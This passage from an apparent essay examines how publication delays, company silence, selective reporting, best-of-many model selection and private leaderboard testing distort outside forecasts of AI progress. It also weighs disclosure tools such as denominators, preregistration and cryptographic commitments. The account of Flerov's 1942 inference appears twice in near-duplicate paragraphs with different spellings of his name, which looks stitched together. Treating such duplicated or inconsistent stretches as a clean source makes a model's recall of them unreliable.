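That agreement would count against the simplest version of the lag explanation. If staff were more optimistic because they used better models at work, they should also rate AI's present abilities higher. But a lag of a few months may make too little difference to show up in a general survey, while a difference in perceived pace widens the gap between forecasts the further ahead they look. In the earlier example, insiders see 14 points of progress a year and outsiders see 7, so extending those rates over four years gives forecasts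 of 56 and 28 points of further progress.

Self-selection would be a strong rival explanation. People who expect AI to make great discoveries are probably more likely to want to work at an AI company, and may be more likely to be hired. If 40% of the public expect this, they would have to be 13.5 times as likely as everyone else to join the company for selection alone to raise the share to 90% among staff. That ratio is not extreme, since most people who doubt AI's potential would never apply. Staff who didn't answer the survey might also be less optimistic, and employees may benefit financially if their company succeeds.

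Insiders can also overestimate the speedup they experience. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its earlier rate. A researcher who writes code in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the experiment to finish.

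Researchers could separate inside knowledge from self-selection by asking people for forecasts before they join an AI company and again a year later. They could also compare the forecasts of employees who use unreleased models with those of colleagues who do not. If they recorded the forecasts, they could later check which group was more accurate.

### What silence can reveal

Outsiders sometimes learn from the absence of publications. In early 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov searched foreign physics journals in a Voronezh library for responses to a discovery he and Konstantin Petrzhak had made two years earlier, that uranium nuclei can split spontaneously. He found none. He also noticed that the leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet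 project.

In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. He was right. They had begun withholding fission papers in 1940 to keep them from Germany, and the Manhattan Project was about to begin. But the letter was not the Soviet government's only warning, because its spies had been reporting on Britain's bomb research since 1941.

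The inference was strong because few other explanations fitted. Fission was the most exciting subject in physics, many groups had been publishing on it, and they went quiet at about the same time. Suppose an observer puts the chance of a secret project at 30%, and thinks such a silence has a 90% chance of occurring if there is a project and 5% if there is not. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a project rises to

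0.3 × 0.9 ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 89%

AI companies, however, keep quiet for many reasons, and an unsuccessful project gives them as much reason to do so as a breakthrough. If the chance of silence is 90% with a breakthrough and 80% without one, then by the same calculation, silence raises the probability of a breakthrough only from 30% to 33%. OpenAI, for example, published no loss figures while its pretraining was making little progress or during the first nine months of rapid improvement. An observer who took the silence as a sign of hidden success would have been wrong for much longer than they were right.

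A change in a company's publishing habits is more informative than silence from a company that has never published. If OpenAI and Anthropic reported the loss of every new base model each quarter, a missing figure would at least raise a specific question, though forecasters still could not tell whether it reflected a failure or a breakthrough. Independent evaluators inside the companies could answer such questions directly. 机器之心 reports that both companies have committed to admitting evaluators who could test unreleased models with access similar to an employee's. How much this helps forecasters will depend on what the companies let the evaluators publish, as METR's experience at Anthropic shows.

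## How selective reporting of AI results distorts forecasts

Selective reporting can make outsiders overestimate what AI can do, which is the opposite of the effect of delay. If a laboratory announces only its successes, forecasters may expect too much even if every announcement is true.

Both errors fit into the earlier model of publication lag. Suppose that capability grows by g points a year, that outsiders learn of results L years late, and that selective reporting inflates the level they see by b points. The error in that level is then

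b − gL

If progress is 14 points a year, a six-month lag makes the visible level 7 points too low. If selective reporting adds 4 points, the visible level is still 3 points too low, but if it adds 12, the level is 5 points too high. The net error can go in either direction, and forecasters cannot count on the two errors cancelling. If the lag and the amount added by selective reporting both stay constant, the visible pace of progress is still correct. But if laboratories make more attempts each year and report only the best, that amount grows and progress looks faster than it is.

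Delayed publication hides the first time AI manages a task, so a forecaster may predict too late a date for that first success. The same forecaster may also expect AI to succeed at the task regularly sooner than it will, because unreported failures make the ability look dependable.

### 372 problems out of about 4,000

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company took advice on the release from an independent group of mathematicians. One manuscript is dated 18 September, so the delay before publication was short for at least some of the work.

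OpenAI also disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*. Without that number, readers could not have told from the announcement which row of this table applied.

| Problems tried | Share with a result | Results to expect from 50 similar problems |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 93% | 46 or 47 |
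| 4,000 (the disclosed figure) | 9.3% | about 5 |
| 40,000 | 0.9% | perhaps 1, probably none |

The 9.3% counts partial progress as well as full solutions, and it applies only to problems like the ones OpenAI chose. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI mostly gave the model a single prompt per problem, so the figure may understate what the model could do with more effort.

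Errors in the papers distort a forecast much less than omitting the denominator of the success rate would have. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. The Xena Project reported in November 2026 that about 45% of the papers, roughly 325, came with code that lets a computer check the proof. Mathematicians have to check the rest by reading them. But even if a tenth of the 372 results were wrong, the success rate would fall only from 9.3% to 8.4%.

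Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had presented ten results from an internal model, but the company had not said how many problems the model failed to solve, as the blogger Willison (2026) pointed out. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500. If that is true, the success rate was about 2% in August and rose less than fivefold by October, while the number of problems with results rose 37-fold. Even then the comparison is loose, since the October problems may have been easier.

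Leaving out failures also makes success look cheap. OpenAI said the tokens needed to find its ten August solutions cost about $2,000, or $200 each. If the model had failed on 490 other problems at the same cost per problem, the total would have been $100,000, or $10,000 per solution. For the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, Carlini and colleagues reported both the cost of the successful run and the cost of all the runs. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but it was one of a thousand that together cost almost $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. They note that the lower figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knew in advance which run would succeed.

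One correct solution to an important open problem shows that AI can produce such work, however many other attempts failed. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* therefore calls the best-known AI results in mathematics an "existence proof". A first working exploit likewise shows that AI can produce one. But forecasters also need to know about the failures to estimate how often an ability works, what it costs and how fast it is improving.

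### The best of ten attempts

A company can also test several versions of a model and report only the best score. Suppose ten versions are equally good, and their scores differ only by luck, following a bell-shaped normal distribution. Any one score has a 6.7% chance of being more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is

1 − 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 50%

To find the average of the best score, let Φ(z) be the probability that one score is less than z standard deviations above the mean. The probability that all N scores are below that level is Φ(z) multiplied by itself N times. Differentiating this gives the distribution of the highest score, whose average is

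E_N = ∫ z N φ(z) Φ(z)^(N−1) dz

Here φ is the height of the bell curve, and the integral covers all values of z. A computer can evaluate it.

| Versions tested | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

If luck moves each score by about 10 points, the highest-scoring of ten equally good versions will appear about 15 points better than it is. Most of that inflation comes from the first few extra attempts, so a forecaster gains more from learning that a company tested ten versions instead of one than from learning that it tested fifty instead of twenty.

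### Private tests before a public ranking

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public ranking of AI models. Users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores. If one model leads another by 100 points, users are expected to prefer it about 64% of the time.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies tested many variants privately and published only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 private variants on the main ranking shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on the ranking for models that interpret images. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies and had its own models on the site.

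The researchers could not see the private scores, so as an experiment they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that the gap between the identical copies was within the expected statistical noise. That is correct, but a company exploits that noise when it picks the highest score. The margins of error were about 20 points, which suggests a standard deviation of about 10. By the table above, the best of 27 identical copies would then score about 20 points too high on average.

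More votes reduce this error, and four times as many halve the noise. LMArena estimated that picking the best of 50 variants adds only about 11 points once each has 3,000 votes. A model with an 11-point lead is expected to win less than 52% of the time. New votes after the release should also bring a score inflated by luck closer to its true level.

The operators objected most strongly to a simulation that seemed to show much larger gains. Singh and colleagues give two figures for the simulated gain, about 100 points from testing ten variants and about 50 from testing twenty. These figures imply that the variants' scores have standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, respectively. As the operators said, the size of the gain depends on how much the researchers assume the variants differ.

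*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note by the operators, adds that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, and says it is fine for a company to use the site to find its best model. Suppose 27 variants differ in real quality with a standard deviation of 20 points, and luck adds noise with a standard deviation of 10. The highest score will be about 45 points above the average, and about 36 of those points are real, according to the shrinkage formula used earlier for stock returns.

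The real part of the score gain can also mislead forecasters. A company that chooses among 27 variants by their Arena scores finds the one that Arena's users like best, which may not be the best at other work. If a rival submitted only one variant, the ranking would exaggerate the difference in general ability between the two companies' models.

The operators first responded publicly that they published only the score of the model a company released. That response disappointed Willison. A company can follow that rule and still use the scores to choose which variant to release.

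Arena has since changed some of its rules. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, a model that a company tested anonymously gets a preliminary score until enough people have voted on it after its release. The site also lists retired models and logs changes to its methods. But companies may still test several variants and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every score and limiting each company to perhaps three private variants at a time. The new rules correct for most of the luck in a chosen variant's score, but outsiders still cannot see how many variants a company tried.

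### What developers can reveal without helping attackers

Developers can often give forecasters the rates, dates and trends they mostly need without giving much help to attackers, who need methods and targets.

| Method | What it reveals | What it hides | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting denominators | How often attempts succeed | How hard the tasks were | Add easy tasks or leave out abandoned attempts |
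| Registering tests in advance | Failures as well as successes | Tests that nobody registered | Try the test privately first |
| Delayed release | Full details, eventually | Recent progress | Extend the delay for unwelcome results |
| Aggregate figures | The overall level and trend | Individual results | Change what counts |
| Confidential auditors | An outsider's judgement | The evidence behind it | Choose a lenient auditor or withhold data |
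| Cryptographic commitments | Later proof that a document existed | Its contents, until the developer opens it | Seal many documents and open only the flattering ones |

A report that gives the number of attempts must also define an attempt. A model that solves a problem in 1% of runs will solve it at least once in ten runs about 9.6% of the time. Two laboratories could report success rates of 1% and 9.6% for equally capable models if one counts each run as an attempt and the other counts each set of ten runs on a problem. Publishing the success rate for a dangerous ability doesn't give attackers a working method, though it helps them estimate what an attack would cost.

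Advance registration works best when outsiders choose the tasks. In early 2026, a group of mathematicians published ten research problems they had already solved and kept the answers encrypted until a set date. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reported that the company had run an internal model on all ten, so readers knew how many problems the model had tried. For some problems, however, OpenAI presented the best of a few attempts, chosen by human judgement, so the answers could still look better than the model's typical work.

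Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* applies the same idea to unsolved problems. It explains that isolated AI solutions are hard to interpret because outsiders may not know how important the problems were or how hard people had tried to solve them. It lists problems that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, and a computer program can check any proposed answer. A company could still try the whole list in private and announce only its successes, but everyone would know how long the list was. For hacking or biology, an evaluator could register the number and difficulty of the tasks while keeping the tasks secret.

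Delayed release gives forecasters details they can check, but changing the delay can create a false trend. In November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortened the company's disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws, and to 45 for others. Suppose Anthropic reports 500 serious flaws a month, publishes each at its deadline, and applies the new window only to new reports. After the first month, flaws reported under the old and new policies will reach their deadlines at the same time. Publications will double to 1,000 a month for two months and then return to 500, even though the models find flaws at the same rate throughout.

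Outsiders also have to check that a developer keeps to its disclosure schedule. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reported in June that ten of Anthropic's findings were still not public after the 90-day deadline. The policy allowed extensions and exceptions, so it was hard to tell whether the company had broken it.

Companies can safely publish aggregate figures on current work, because an attacker who learns that Anthropic has reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects still does not know where to look. But the totals can change for reasons that forecasters would not guess. Three of Anthropic's totals were lower in November than in October, partly because many reported flaws had turned out to be duplicates of its other findings, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*.

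From late August to early November, the number of findings that outside firms had reviewed rose by 1,368, while the number confirmed as valid rose by 1,433, according to figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Firms cannot confirm more findings than they review, so someone must have reclassified or removed older ones. A forecaster therefore should not take the rise in the confirmed share, from 91.4% to 94.2%, as evidence that the models had become more accurate.

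A confidential auditor could check the records behind such totals. METR's access to Anthropic's internal data served a similar purpose, though readers could not see much of the evidence. Auditors could help forecasters more by confirming a few specific facts, such as how many problems a model attempted, how many versions a company tested and when each result arrived. None of these facts would help someone build an exploit. Once the developer has seen the answers, it should not be able to choose which ones the auditor may publish.

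### How Anthropic sealed its findings

A cryptographic commitment lets a developer prove what it knew at an earlier date. The developer first publishes a document's hash, then publishes the document itself later. Nobody can feasibly find a different document with the same hash, so the developer cannot swap in another one.

The document must also be hard to guess. If a laboratory sealed only a test score between 0.0 and 100.0, an outsider could hash all 1,001 possible scores and see which one matched. The laboratory can prevent this by adding a long random string to the document before hashing it, then revealing the string together with the score.

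Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that the files behind the hashes they published in April 2026 "could be empty". They promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the affected party, so readers who don't know when Anthropic reported the flaw can't tell when the link is due.

The public ledger that followed is more detailed. Each sealed document names the project, describes the flaw, and lists the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings at the time. It also contains a hash of the proof of concept, so Anthropic can later prove which exploit it had without putting the exploit in the document. Sealing the severity ratings helps forecasters because Anthropic cannot quietly lower the original rating if a flaw that Claude rated critical turns out to be minor.

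The ledger's dates are weaker evidence. According to ThreatCluster's *Disclosure ledger*, which reproduces an earlier description of the ledger, Anthropic would publish each hash "immediately" after an outside firm had validated the flaw. But Garrity reported that the ledger was not updated between its launch on 22 May and about the start of September. A hash that first appeared in September cannot prove that Anthropic knew of a flaw in June, whatever date the ledger gives. Outsiders can rely only on the day someone other than Anthropic first saved a copy of the entry.

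A more general weakness is that people can choose which sealed documents to open. Someone could seal all 1,024 possible predictions for ten coin tosses and later open only the correct one. Anthropic partly guards against this by keeping withdrawn hashes in the ledger, so outsiders can count them. But if it withdraws an entry before revealing the flaw, outsiders never learn what the document contained. Anthropic may have withdrawn the entry because the finding was wrong, or only because it edited the document and sealed a new version.

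The ledger also doesn't list everything Anthropic knew. On 2 November, it had 7,349 entries, but the models had produced 37,966 candidates. Anthropic's models may have found an important flaw even if it is missing from the ledger.

Laboratories could avoid most of these problems by using commitments for capability tests. Suppose a laboratory registers 40 tests of a new model and names a date for opening the results. After the tests, it publishes 40 hashes at once, and an auditor confirms that each one matches a complete result. On the opening date, outsiders could see every failure and calculate the publication lag exactly. If some results were too dangerous to publish, the auditor could release the success rate instead. Before the opening date, forecasters could learn nothing from the hashes about how capable the model was, so the laboratory would also have to publish an aggregate score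 to inform current forecasts.
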